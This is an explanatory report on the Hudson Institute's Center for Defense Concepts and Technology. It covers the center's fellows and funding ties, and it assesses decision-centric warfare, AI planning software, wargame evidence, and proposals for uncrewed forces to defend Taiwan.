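# Hudson Institute's Center for Defense Concepts and Technology: Bryan Clark, Dan Patt and Military AI

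## What is the center, and who are the people behind it?

The Center for Defense Concepts and Technology studies how new technology changes the way armed forces fight, and what the United States should buy and practice as a result. It belongs to the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank that the strategist Herman Kahn founded in 1961. Bryan Clark, a retired Navy submariner, directs the center. Its other senior fellows include Dan Patt, an aerospace engineer who once helped run an office at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, and Timothy Walton, who works on missiles, logistics and bases. They most often have China in mind as the opponent.

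Hudson opened the center on July 20, 2020, according to Mercury Systems' press release *Mercury's CTO Dr. William Conley Selected as Advisor* (2020), which announced that Conley had joined the center's advisory board. The event list on Hudson Institute's *Center for Defense Concepts and Technology* page starts earlier, in May 2020, when Clark discussed the book *The Kill Chain* with its author, Christian Brose, who was also one of the center's first advisers.

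The founding statement, Hudson Institute's *Hudson Launches New Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, treats information and decision-making as central to military competition. It says that because the rivals of the United States have improving weapons and the advantage of geography, American forces can no longer rely on attrition, which means winning by destroying the enemy's forces piece by piece. They need maneuver and "decision superiority" instead. Tools for handling information would therefore matter to this century's armed forces as chemistry, physics and materials science mattered to the last century's. The statement offers no evidence for these claims, which the center was meant to provide. A newer page, Hudson Institute's *At a Glance*, repeats the passage almost word for word and still calls this the center's "initial research."

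Clark gave a fuller account to Federal News Network when the center was new. He said the usual way to warn Iran was to send an aircraft carrier into the Persian Gulf, but Iran now has missiles that can reach the carrier, and pictures of one on fire would do damage even if it stayed afloat. Smaller ships working with uncrewed vehicles might deter Iran at lower cost. His interviewer pointed out that drones and AI are cheap and everyone can get them. Clark agreed that the United States would not regain the technological lead it had in the Cold War, and said its edge would have to come from how it used the same technology and from well-trained people. He said these together might present China with a picture too complex to "decipher and then quickly defeat," and that this might be enough to protect Taiwan or the Japanese-held Senkaku Islands.

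### Four ideas behind the work

Command and control (C2) means the people, procedures and systems through which commanders decide what their forces do and direct them. It includes a general's staff, radios and map displays. A decision-support system is C2 software that analyzes data and proposes or ranks options for a human who decides. It might list four ways to attack a group of ships, with the missiles, fuel and time each would take. The software produces the initial list, and the commander can pick an option, change it or reject them all.

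In a wargame, people play opposing commanders. They make moves, an umpire or a computer model works out the results, and play continues from there. Wargames are useful for exposing a plan's weak points and showing how people react to surprise. They are much less useful for prediction, because a few games with particular players make a small sample and the rules already reflect the designer's beliefs about which weapons work.

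An uncrewed system is a vehicle with no one aboard. An operator elsewhere may control it by radio. An autonomous system carries out some or all of a task without a human directing each step. Many vehicles combine remote control and autonomy. For example, an operator gives an uncrewed boat a destination, and the boat steers itself around other traffic. Remote control needs a working radio link, which an enemy can jam, and it keeps an operator busy for as long as the vehicle is moving. Autonomy reduces both problems but leaves some judgments to software.

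### Clark, Patt and Walton

Clark served on submarines as an enlisted sailor and then as an officer, and was chief engineer and operations officer at the Navy's nuclear power training unit. He worked on the Navy's headquarters staff from 2004 to 2011, though Hudson Institute's *Bryan Clark* page dates his retirement from the Navy to 2008. He led studies in the Assessment Division, worked on modeling and simulation, and took part in two Quadrennial Defense Reviews, the Pentagon's periodic reviews of strategy and forces. He then became special assistant to the chief of naval operations, the Navy's top officer, and ran that officer's Commander's Action Group. There he led development of Navy strategy and worked on undersea warfare and the electromagnetic spectrum, the radio and radar frequencies that forces use to sense and communicate.

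From 2013 to 2019 Clark was a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments (CSBA), another Washington think tank. He studied new technology and future warfare there for government customers including DARPA and the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range comparisons of military power. Submarines survive by staying hidden, and electronic warfare works by disrupting what the enemy can see and hear. Clark's background in both probably helped lead him to think of war as a contest over who understands the situation.

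Patt came to similar ideas through engineering. He has a doctorate in aerospace engineering from the University of Michigan and worked on robotics and uncrewed systems in the car and aerospace industries. According to Hudson Institute's *Dan Patt* page, he was deputy director of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office, where he managed investments in command and control, decision aids, communications, intelligence and electronic warfare, and launched the Mosaic Warfare initiative. In 2017 he also helped the deputy secretary of defense define a new modernization effort for the 2018 National Defense Strategy.

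Patt also cofounded Vecna Robotics, which makes warehouse robots and the software that coordinates their work, and was its chief executive. Running a warehouse involves matching many machines and people to a constantly changing list of jobs. That is roughly the problem Patt wants military C2 software to solve, but military systems also have to cope with an enemy jamming their radios and attacking them. He joined the center as an adjunct fellow and is now a senior fellow.

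Walton covers the parts of the subject that better software helps least. Hudson Institute's *Timothy A. Walton* page lists his fields as force development, air and missile defense, long-range missiles, and logistics and posture, which means where forces are stationed and how supplies reach them. He too came from CSBA, where he led and contributed to studies and wargames for the US government and its allies. Before that he worked for two consulting firms, Alios and Delex. He led studies for the Navy and Army on future technology and on American and Chinese concepts, and he helped companies with "capture shaping," or positioning a firm to win a contract. He also studied Chinese at Nanjing University.

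Hudson's 2024 staff list includes two more fellows at the center, David Byrd and Michael Roberts. Byrd and Clark wrote a report on Japan's armed forces, which they presented in June 2026. Roberts has taken part in the center's events on shipping and the Arctic.

### Studies, events and testimony

The center mainly produces written reports, and from the start the Pentagon sponsored or partnered on some of them. In the Federal News Network interview, Clark named four studies then under way. One, on Mosaic Warfare, was for DARPA. Another, on what ships the Navy should have, was being done "in concert with" the Office of the Secretary of Defense. The other two were on military uses of 5G networks and on using uncrewed systems to hunt submarines. Clark and Walton both bring wargaming skills to such work.

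The center also holds regular public conversations in which Clark, Patt or both talk with a general, a legislator or an executive, often on a subject the center is writing about. In December 2024, Aditi Kumar, deputy director of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, discussed Replicator, a program to field drones quickly. In June 2025, Representatives Mike Rogers and Adam Smith discussed the SPEED Act, their bill to change how the Pentagon buys weapons. A June 2026 event was billed as a conversation with Emil Michael, under secretary for research and engineering at the Department of War (the Defense Department's current name for itself). These guests are good evidence that the center has access to senior officials and legislators, but an official can speak at an event without changing any plans, so the appearances are only weak evidence of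 influence.

Hudson Institute's *Center for Defense Concepts and Technology* page lists a March 2025 conversation between Clark and Wahid Nawabi, chief executive of the drone maker AeroVironment, about how the military could make fuller use of autonomous systems. The center also works with Apex Defense on the Apex Defense Conference, a two-day meeting of soldiers, procurement officials, startups and investors. Clark spoke there in April 2025, and both he and Walton spoke there in January 2026.

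Hudson Institute's *2024 Annual Report* says that its experts also testified to Congress that year, on topics including getting commercial software into weapons faster and making the Pentagon more efficient. The center regularly works on both.

### Ties to industry and government

Seven people sat on the founding advisory board, and four of them held company posts. Brose was chief strategy officer of Anduril, which builds autonomous weapons and the software that runs them. William Conley was chief technology officer of Mercury Systems, a maker of defense electronics. Tony Ierardi, a retired Army general, worked for the defense software firm Rebellion Defense, and John Evans was chief executive of Carillon Technologies. The other three were Jonathan Greenert, a former chief of naval operations; Michael Fantini, a retired Air Force general; and Jaymie Durnan of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Clark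 told Federal News Network that the board's members were helping to develop the research agenda. It is unclear whether the board still meets. An older page, Hudson Institute's *About the Center for Defense Concepts and Technology*, lists the same seven people with their 2020 job titles, but the newer page doesn't mention a board.

Patt's biography says that he currently supports strategy at STR, a defense technology company, and the automation and technology investment practice of Thomas H. Lee Partners, a private investment firm.

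Then there is the money that Hudson itself receives. The institute took in $32.9 million in 2024. Investments produced 44 percent of that, individuals gave 24 percent, foundations 17 percent, corporations 15 percent and governments about 1 percent. So corporations of every kind, airlines and retailers included, supplied roughly a quarter of what came from outside donors. Hudson publishes its donors by size of gift, and the 2024 list includes these defense companies:

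| Gift to Hudson, 2024 | Defense companies |
|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | Boeing, General Dynamics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman |
| $20,000 to $49,999 | Epirus, Palantir |
| $5,000 to $19,999 | American Rheinmetall Defense, General Dynamics Electric Boat, Huntington Ingalls |

Some of Hudson's closest links to defense companies are through its donors and trustees. Neal Blue gave Hudson at least $100,000 in 2024, and Linden Blue is a trustee. Liberation News, a socialist outlet, has identified them as the chairman and vice chairman of General Atomics, which makes the Reaper drone. Clark and Patt hosted the president of the company's aircraft business in March 2024 for a talk on uncrewed systems. In September 2026 a General Atomics vice president joined Clark and two Pentagon officials on a Hudson panel about weapons production, *Ending Self-Imposed Scarcity* (Hudson Institute, 2026).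 Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of Palantir, which sells data and AI software to the military, is also a trustee and donor. Hudson gave its annual award to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp (Hudson Institute, 2025).

People also move from Hudson into government. Hudson's *Annual Report 2025* says that several colleagues took posts in the new administration, some in the Department of War.

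The Quincy Institute, a think tank that advocates a less military foreign policy, runs a public tracker of Pentagon contractors' donations to think tanks. It ranked Hudson fifth among American think tanks for such funding from 2019 to 2023, with at least $2.24 million. The Atlantic Council came first with $10.27 million. Hudson's total averages about $450,000 a year, which is under 2 percent of what Hudson spent in 2024. The true share is higher because the tracker counts each donation at the bottom of its reported range. Hudson discloses enough about its donors to be ranked, but Quincy Institute's *Think Tank Funding Tracker Provides Insight into Cheerleading of Iran War* (2026) found that about 40 percent of leading think tanks name no donors.

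Hudson's stated policy is to accept US government grants and contracts and support from democratic allies, but to refuse contributions from nondemocratic governments and their citizens. This policy does not restrict donations from American arms makers or from allies with a stake in the center's subject, such as Taiwan, whose representative office in Washington gave at least $50,000 in 2024. Hudson holds off-the-record briefings for larger donors every two months, and Clark was among the center directors who briefed supporters in 2024.

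None of this proves that a donor paid for a particular conclusion. Freeman (2023), in *Defense Contractor Funded Think Tanks Dominate Ukraine Debate*, found a clear correlation between arms-industry money and think tanks' positions on Ukraine, but did not try to show causation. Companies may give to people who already agree with them. Such funding is also common. In the same brief, the Quincy Institute counted 21 think tanks that took it, out of 27 with identifiable donors.

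Not all of Hudson's donors would gain from the center's advice, either. Huntington Ingalls builds the Navy's aircraft carriers, and Clark has said since 2020 that carriers may be becoming obsolete. The worry about donors' interests is stronger with the newer companies. In the Federal News Network interview, Clark argued that the Pentagon may have to pay prices it would normally refuse, because a technology firm used to large returns will not sell for a 10 percent profit. His argument about incentives is reasonable, but companies like Anduril and Rebellion Defense would also like the Pentagon to believe it.

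Patt's advisory roles are a more direct interest than donors' gifts to the Hudson Institute. He advises the defense company STR and an investor in automation while writing about what the military should buy. The donor list does not show whose work each gift paid for. Patt's biography discloses both roles but describes STR only as a "national security technology provider," so a reader would have to look elsewhere to learn which of its products the center's proposals might favor.

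## What is decision-centric warfare, and how well has it been tested?

Decision-centric warfare means trying to win by improving one's own decisions and degrading the enemy's, more than by destroying enemy forces. Clark and Patt developed the idea at CSBA with Harrison Schramm, an operations researcher and former Navy helicopter pilot. The three published an early version, called "decision maneuver," in the online journal *Over the Horizon* in April 2019. They argued that using a new technology to do old work faster gives a military only a brief advantage, because rivals soon have the same technology. Their example was Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to interpret images. It made that work faster and more accurate but didn't change how the military planned missions or chose targets.

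Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) give the full version of the concept in *Mosaic Warfare*, a February 2020 CSBA study that DARPA sponsored. They say American commanders still mostly plan for attrition, and they argue against it as the center's founding statement later did. A decision-centric force would instead present the enemy with several dilemmas at once, by which they mean situations where every feasible choice looks bad. For example, an enemy that gathers its air defenses around its missile launchers leaves its radars exposed.

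They borrow from John Boyd, a military theorist who divided decision-making into four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. They target the "orient" step because satellites and cheap sensors make it almost impossible to stop an enemy from observing. Enemy commanders would see the ships and drones but struggle to tell which ones matter and what they will do next.

The approach also differs from Network-Centric Warfare, a late-1990s concept whose supporters pictured a commander who could see the whole theater of war and talk to every unit in it. Clark and colleagues expect the enemy to jam and attack the links this requires, as China's concept of "system destruction warfare" calls for, so they want a force that can fight without them.

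### Mosaic Warfare and the optionality advantage

Mosaic Warfare is DARPA's version of the idea. It would replace some large, multipurpose units with many small, specialized ones that commanders can combine as needed. For instance, a frigate and several uncrewed vessels might replace three destroyers. Most of today's force would stay. For their wargames, Clark and colleagues built a Mosaic force with about $100 billion of the $2.3 trillion they expected the Pentagon to spend on procurement from 2019 to 2035.

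At Hudson, Clark and Patt based the argument on what they call an optionality advantage, which means having more, and more varied, workable courses of action than the opponent. At a March 2021 event quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Optionality* (2021), Clark said that options come from the design of the force and from how commanders control it. A later Hudson report proposed letting commanders in the field combine units from different services shortly before using them. The center's 2026 work shifts to adaptation between engagements.

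In a made-up example, four large ships that each carry sensors, jammers and missiles can form 15 different groups, counting single ships (2⁴ − 1). Twelve small vessels carrying the same equipment, four with sensors, four with jammers and four with missiles, can form 4,095 groups (2¹² − 1). Of these, 64 are trios with one vessel of each kind (4 × 4 × 4).

Most of the 4,095 groups are useless in practice. Of these, 720 lack a sensor, a jammer or a shooter, and most of the others use more vessels than the job needs, which leaves fewer for anything else. Even a sensible trio may include a vessel that is too far away, short of fuel or out of radio contact. Each extra vessel roughly doubles the number of groups, so thirty vessels can form more than a billion. A planning staff with only a few minutes can't search them all and will probably use a handful of familiar groupings. Software could search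 far more of them and show the commander a few good ones.

But these totals overstate the small vessels' advantage. If the four large ships can share data, a commander can combine any ship's sensor with any ship's jammer and any ship's missiles, which also makes 64 combinations. Clark and colleagues accept that large units could create this complexity in theory, but argue that such ships are too expensive to buy in large numbers and need protection, so in practice they have less freedom to move. The gain therefore comes mostly from having many cheap vessels that a commander can spread out and risk losing.

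### Human command and machine control

Clark and colleagues call their method of control "human command and machine control." It works like this:

1. The commander decides on an overall approach and enters the tasks, with the location, timing, priority and acceptable risk of each. The commander also estimates the enemy's strength.
2. The software shows which units are in communication, and the commander picks the ones it may use.
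3. Each available unit sends a "bid" for tasks, based on its position, equipment and condition. Clark and colleagues compare this to a ride-sharing app finding a nearby driver with the right car.
4. The software combines the best bids into one or more courses of action, each with its units, tactics and movements.
5. The commander chooses one, or changes the tasks and runs the software again. Staff send out the orders, though software might do this later.
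6. As the enemy destroys units or new targets appear, the commander and the software regroup the remaining units.

The software in this scheme never chooses the goals. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to check its proposals closely at first and to accept more of them as it builds a track record.

If jamming cuts a headquarters off from half its vessels, a junior officer on a frigate takes command of the vessels still in range. The officer follows the last instructions and plans with the same software. The two groups share data whenever a link returns. While the link is down, each uses its own sensors and computer models to predict what the other is doing.

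Armed forces already expect junior leaders to act on their own when they lose contact with their commanders, a practice called mission command. In *The Emergence of Decision-Centric Warfare*, a chapter for a 2021 symposium in Japan, Clark argues that junior leaders without a planning staff would fall back on habits the enemy can predict. Under his concept, software would do some of that staff's work. He makes a related criticism of Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), the Pentagon's effort to connect the forces of all its services, arguing that connecting more units gives commanders more options but doesn't help them choose.

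### The three wargames

CSBA tested the concept in three wargames set in about 2035. In the first, a US task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist an overthrow. In the second, the task force faced a regional power that was attacking American allies, and had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities and recover nuclear material. In the third and hardest, it had to break up a network of radars, missiles and air defenses in Tanzania and Kenya during a larger war in the Indian Ocean. The designers chose conflicts that were unlikely to escalate into large-scale war, so none of the games resembled an invasion of Taiwan.

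In each game, a Traditional team commanded the kind of force the Pentagon already intended to have, and planned much as staffs do today. A Mosaic side commanded forces of roughly equal total capability. It had a command group and three planning groups, each with a third of the Mosaic units and a mock-up of the planning software. The mock-up offered three courses of action at a time. Nobody played the enemy. Umpires moved its forces according to a script they could change, and worked out the results with a computer model that had no random element.

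| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Complexity: the natural logarithm of the number of ways a group's units could link a sensor, a command post and a weapon | In game three, the lower quartile of Mosaic scores was above the upper quartile of Traditional scores |
| Simultaneous actions | The Mosaic side carried out more in games two and three, but its lead shrank in game three |
| Planning delay | Shorter and more consistent for the Mosaic groups |
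| Overmatch: the ratio of American to enemy strength in a fight | In game three, the Mosaic side accepted low ratios across many tasks, built up high ones at the main missile sites, then spread out again. The Traditional team also began with many attacks, but heavy losses forced it to make them one after another |
| Losses | In game three, the Mosaic side lost more units, but they cost less than a third as much as the Traditional team's losses |

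In the third game, only the Mosaic team achieved its objectives, and it did so after two of the three phases. The Traditional team spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time to plan a sixth.

The designers assumed that engineers had already solved four hard problems: logistics, communications, planning software and autonomous systems. The software assumption matters most, since the Mosaic groups planned quickly largely because the software gave them what they considered "85 percent solutions" that they only had to adjust. The games used only a mock-up of it, which had very simplified units and could not simulate a battle as a real version would. They show how a Mosaic force might perform if the software worked, but they did not test whether it would.

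CSBA also wanted to know whether commanders would trust the software. They did, but Clark and colleagues report that players tended to accept its plans "without significant question or analysis." The rules barred players from writing their own plans, so anyone who disliked all three options had to change the tasks and try again. Players also relied on the score the software gave each plan, although the score did not truly measure the force's capability. Their behavior looks at least as much like over-reliance as well-founded trust.

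The comparison between the teams is also flawed. The Mosaic side had different forces, planning software and more players, and no team tried the traditional force with the software, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference contributed. Clark and colleagues accept that the Traditional team might have planned faster with better tools. In the third game, that team narrowed the gap in simultaneous actions mainly by leaving more of the tactics to subordinate commanders, which requires no new equipment.

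The complexity result shows little by itself, because a force with more parts will usually have more possible combinations. The important question is whether the complexity confuses enemy commanders, and the games could not test this without a live opponent. Clark and colleagues say so plainly and ask for future games that include one. Until someone runs them, the claim that gives decision-centric warfare its name remains mostly theoretical.

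The sample was also very small, at three games with one Traditional team in each, and some players took part more than once. DARPA paid for the test of its own concept, which Patt had helped launch there. These limits don't make the results wrong, and Clark and colleagues say they did not mean their work as conclusive proof. But a repeat by people with no stake in the idea would be better evidence than another game run by its supporters.

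### Later tests

DARPA, Marine Corps University and an Army Reserve command ran another series of games. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the results showed that the concept was viable. DARPA had also been a partner in the earlier games, so these results are only partly independent support.

RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, took a more abstract approach. In *Findings on Mosaic Warfare from a Colonel Blotto Game*, Grana, Lamb and O'Donoughue (2021) studied Mosaic Warfare using a game in which two sides divide their forces among several battlefields. They recommended further work with more realistic targets and with weapons that can run out. A separate policy game, in RAND's *Acquiring a Mosaic Force*, suggested that the Pentagon probably could not buy a whole Mosaic force on the timescale of military operations, even if it could afford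 one.

The planning software has had more direct tests. In 2025 the Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which human staff and software solved the same kinds of planning problem. In the second experiment, the staff produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. However, an Air Force general told reporters that some of the software's plans were not viable, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. In its own account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the Air Force rated the software as accurate as the humans.

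The third experiment went better. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the humans typically took 19 minutes and that 48 percent of their plans were viable. Software produced plans in under a minute, and the best tool reached 97 percent. This comparison sets the best of several tools against typical human performance, and many of the participants faced problems outside their normal training. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), an Air Force colonel explained that the company behind the best tool had also reformatted all the briefing material so that its software could read it. Proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps toward a finished plan, and the colonel said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

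Even so, the wargames' boldest assumption looks much more reasonable now than it did in 2020. But the DASH experiments tested whether plans were workable, not whether they would surprise an enemy.

Commanders already use AI in real operations, mostly to find and strike targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how 20 people in an Army unit used the Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. In the 2026 war on Iran, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets and used AI to help prioritize them, according to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026). This resembles the practice Clark, Patt and Schramm complained about in 2019, in which a military uses AI to speed up the way it already fights.

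### Objections and replies

A destroyer's radar can pass a target to the ship's missiles through a cable. If the radar and the missiles are on different vessels, they need a radio link, which an enemy can jam. So a force designed to survive jamming may need more radio links than the one it replaces. Clark and colleagues reply that each unit needs to reach only its neighbors, which relay messages onward, and that the software gives each commander only the units within reach. These measures reduce the force's exposure to jamming but don't eliminate it. Clark and colleagues included jamming in their wargames, but they also assumed that all the Mosaic units' communications systems could work together, which they call a significant challenge.

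Small units also carry less fuel and often have nobody aboard to fix a fault. In the games, larger units carried them forward or they were already waiting nearby, and the designers then treated them as expendable. The scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, so most larger units could manage on the supplies they carried. A war in the western Pacific could last longer and cover far greater distances. Clark and colleagues suggest advance stockpiles, automated resupply and 3D printing, and say the subject needs more research. Until that research is done, the small units' cost advantage is uncertain, because the figure for losses leaves out the ships, aircraft and depots that support them.

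Some enemies may accept attrition. The Hudson Institute report on combining units says that attrition is "receding" as a way to achieve national goals. But Clark concedes that leaders fighting for their government's survival would be more likely to use it, and that the firepower and toughness of individual units could then matter as much as good decisions. China's leaders might well see defeat over Taiwan as a threat to their rule. An enemy that can't tell which vessels matter could also fire at all of them, if it has enough weapons. Clark and colleagues think this would put the enemy at a disadvantage, but that depends on what its missiles cost compared with the vessels they hit.

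Clark and colleagues acknowledge that an opponent confused by a deployment might read it as preparation for an attack, or as weakness, and strike first. They would keep some familiar large units near the front to make American intentions clearer.

The last objection is that commanders will rely too much on the software. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* (April 2025) warns that AI systems often fail in situations unlike their training data, that data about war are scarce, and that no system can remove the uncertainty about what an enemy will do. These limits are a particular problem for Mosaic Warfare, whose supporters want plans that break with doctrine because the enemy won't expect them. The software will have the least relevant training data for such plans, and officers will find them the hardest to check against their own experience.

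*AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision-support systems. These systems narrow the options a person sees before that person decides, yet officials tend to assume the systems are safer because a human still makes the decision. An enemy might corrupt the systems' data, and officers who often defer to them may lose the skill to judge a situation themselves. The memo also cites research in which AI models tended to escalate simulated nuclear crises when time was short.

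Training alone does not prevent over-reliance on automation. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes how even highly trained pilots can trust it too much, partly because of the design of the interfaces.

Clark and colleagues want the software to explain its plans, for example with a map of the intended movements. Some players in the games asked for such explanations, but the mock-up couldn't provide them. CSET recommends that commanders set limits on when and where their forces may use these systems, and that operators train and qualify on them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways would make a named person accountable for each engagement and require careful human review of every target the software suggests. These checks take time, and Clark and colleagues admit that even rerunning the software for a better plan could reduce a Mosaic force's speed advantage.

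## How would the center use uncrewed forces against China?

In American air campaigns, aircraft usually fly to bases near the enemy, fuel and weapons follow, and the attack starts when commanders are ready. The center's fellows think China could wreck this buildup before it was complete. In *Flipping the Script*, a proposal to redesign the US Air Force, Walton and Patt (2026) describe a Chinese rocket force that has the world's largest stock of ballistic, cruise and hypersonic missiles and can hit runways, fuel tanks and parked aircraft in Japan, Guam and beyond. They cite wargames at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, in which the United States lost hundreds of aircraft, 90 percent of them on the ground.

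China would also be fighting close to home, while the United States has commitments worldwide. Clark and Patt argue that better links between American sensors and weapons won't make up for this disadvantage, because China can field targets faster and more cheaply than the Pentagon can create effective shots at them.

Chinese doctrine treats war as a confrontation between two "operational systems," each with five parts: command, firepower, information warfare, reconnaissance and support. System destruction warfare means attacking the points that hold the enemy's system together, so that its remaining forces can't coordinate. Against the United States, the targets would include command posts, radar aircraft, communications and fuel depots. Clark and Patt want to use a similar approach against China.

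### A force for one scenario

In a Hudson report of March 2024, Clark and Patt proposed a hedge force, a specialized and largely uncrewed force for one hard scenario, in this case a Chinese invasion of Taiwan at short notice. *Use “Hedge Forces” to Break the Pentagon’s Force-Structure Death Spiral* describes a "mobile minefield" of uncrewed vehicles near Taiwan's coast. The minefield would sink or disable some of the troop ships and slow the others, which would make them easier targets for long-range American missiles. Clark and Patt put the cost of buying and owning it at about that of two of the Navy's planned DDG(X) destroyers, or one SSN(X) submarine.

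The rest of the military would then have less need to reorganize for the defense of Taiwan. According to the report's summary in NOSI's *Hedging Bets* (2024), the Pentagon could keep more of the troop formations, amphibious ships and aircraft that are less important for stopping an invasion but essential elsewhere.

*Airpower for the Post-Dominance World* supports this with records of American air deployments from 1943 to 2010. The United States deployed its air forces at peak intensity for about 5 percent of that time, during the worst fighting of the Second World War. Clark and Patt conclude that the ordinary force should suit the other 95 percent. The records do show that such demands are rare. But the 5 percent comes from a single war, and a count starting in 1946 would have found no such period, so the figure is very weak evidence of how likely a war over Taiwan is.

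An earlier Hudson study tested a prototype called the Taiwan Bulwark Activation Force. Small, dispersed units attacked the landing force while bombers and submarines targeted the better-protected Chinese warships. American fighters and surface ships joined later. Projected American losses fell from as much as 90 percent to 18 percent. Some of that reduction must come from keeping fighters and ships out of the most dangerous phase.

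### The Navy design

In 2020, Hudson proposed a more uncrewed Navy of 581 ships, including 80 corvettes (small warships), 99 uncrewed surface vessels and 40 uncrewed submarines, according to NOSI's *Hudson Recommends 581 Ships, New Class of Corvette* (2020). Hudson Institute's *Battle Force 2045 Could Work If Defense Leaders Show Some Discipline* estimates that the Navy could have built this fleet with its fiscal 2021 shipbuilding budget, adjusted for inflation. The fleet would have cost moderately more to run than the existing one.

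The newer design keeps a smaller version of today's fleet for most tasks and adds hedge forces for particular regions. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (Clark 2025) proposes basing these forces permanently at allied ports, so that they could respond quickly and the Navy would need fewer vessels than if it rotated them from the United States.

Clark describes two groups of forces for defending Taiwan. The first would fill the Taiwan Strait with drone boats, undersea vehicles and loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target. American commanders call this the "hellscape." It would delay China's troop ships and supply targeting information. The second group would fire larger missiles from submarines and from the Modular Attack Surface Craft, a planned family of uncrewed vessels, the largest of which would carry 16 missiles.

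Hudson's wargames and modeling suggest that uncrewed vessels work best with 16 to 32 missiles each. A vessel with fewer often can't get through a target's defenses alone, so it has to coordinate with others over links the enemy may jam. A vessel with more is easier to find and valuable enough for the enemy to fire several salvos at it, and the enemy may attack before it has used its missiles well. Clark doesn't say how many vessels the Navy would need or what the whole force would cost.

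Clark wants sailors on corvettes to command, maintain and protect the uncrewed vessels. He wants the Navy to buy at least two corvettes for the price of each planned Constellation-class frigate, which the Congressional Budget Office put at $1.4 billion or more. Clark rejects the frigate partly because its 32 launch cells hold too few missiles to defend another ship. The corvette would also have 32 cells, but they would hold offensive missiles. Clark would leave the defense of other ships to destroyers and a new cruiser, which would carry more than 130 missiles and likely cost over $5 billion per ship.

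### The Air Force design

Both air reports divide the Air Force into three parts. The Edge Force would fight from trucks and small teams close to China. The Pulsed Force, mostly bombers, would strike from a distance at intervals. The Core Force would contain nearly everything else the Air Force now flies, including fighters, tankers and transports.

Only the Edge Force is new. Walton and Patt would buy these units:

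| Edge Force unit | Number | Job | Estimated price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-ship drone group | 7 | Attack the invasion fleet | Under $100 million per group, with 450 drones at $125,000 each |
| Balloon squadron | 7 | Watch for aircraft from the stratosphere | As little as $500,000 per balloon |
| Ground targeting squadron | 30 | Track aircraft with sensors that are hard to detect | $10–20 million per team |
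| Very long-range missile squadron | 15 | Shoot down bombers and radar aircraft more than 500 nautical miles away | About $375 million per squadron |
| Counter-air drone squadron | 7 | Wait in an area and attack enemy aircraft | $4 million per drone |

All of this would cost $27.2 billion over ten years, including development and operation. Walton and Patt would spend more, about $36 billion, to protect 40 airfields with aircraft shelters, buried fuel tanks, runway repair kits and missile defenses.

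None of the Edge Force's weapons needs a runway, but many other uncrewed aircraft do. Clark and Patt point out that the Air Force's first drone wingmen, at $25–30 million each, will need runways and support much like a fighter's. They will therefore be as vulnerable as crewed fighters to missile attacks on their bases.

The two reports disagree in places, although Patt worked on both. Clark and Patt would shrink the Core Force and advise against buying the E-7, a crewed radar aircraft that costs a billion dollars. Walton and Patt keep the same number of Core Force aircraft in their main design, and each of the four forces they tested includes 26 E-7s.

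### Testing the Air Force design

Walton and Patt ran a computer simulation of the first week of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in about 2035. China attacks with 532 vessels, and American intelligence gives a week's warning. They estimated that China would need to land 322 shiploads of troops to hold enough ground to conquer the rest of the island. The results are averages, taken over 1,000 runs each for the first three forces.

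| | Current plan | More of the same | Balanced force | Balanced force, no extra money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra cost over ten years | None | About $100 billion | $75–100 billion | None |
| Shiploads landed | 380 | 341 | 139 | 205 |
| Share of US aircraft lost | 14% | 16% | 6% | 13% |
| Share of Chinese aircraft lost | 1% | 1% | 22% | 9% |
| Airfields fighters could still use | 45% | 35% | 95% | 75% |

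The second column is the most persuasive. Adding nearly 500 aircraft barely helped, because China destroyed so many of them on the ground and the extra fighters needed tankers that the Air Force didn't have. This is good evidence for spending on shelters and fuel before buying more fighters.

The case for the drones is weaker. The balanced force adds the Edge Force, protects the airfields and moves some bombers closer, so its overall result doesn't isolate the effect of the drones. When Walton and Patt halved the Edge Force and changed nothing else, the number of shiploads landed rose by just over 1 percent, from 139 to about 141. Increasing the Edge Force by half made even less difference. It is hard to conclude from these figures that the drones are what stops the invasion, though halving the force doesn't show what would happen without it, since the first few units may provide most of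 the benefit.

The size of the Edge Force mattered much more in the air. Halving the force cut the ratio of Chinese to American aircraft losses by 68 percent. Walton and Patt call the force's potential "enormous" but ask for critical analysis of it.

Changes on the Chinese side affected the landing more. If Chinese ships' missile defenses were 50 percent more effective, about 244 shiploads got ashore. If China brought 50 percent more vessels, 350 shiploads got ashore and the invasion succeeded.

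Walton and Patt's simulation also suggests that the plan in the other air report would save American aircraft but make Taiwan harder to defend. In that report, Clark and Patt want the Core Force to arrive in strength only after the other two parts have weakened the enemy, and this order did better in their own simpler model. In the simulation, with a quarter of the aircraft held in reserve, delaying part of the Core Force cut American losses from 178 aircraft to 120 but raised the number of shiploads China landed from 139 to 276. With half in reserve, the delay led to the loss of Taiwan.

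Walton and Patt say they did not intend the simulation to predict a war. It covers one week and assumes that Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and other allies let American forces fight from their territory. The Edge Force depends on this permission more than fighters do, because its launchers must be in place before the war starts.

### An anti-ship drone from launch to attack

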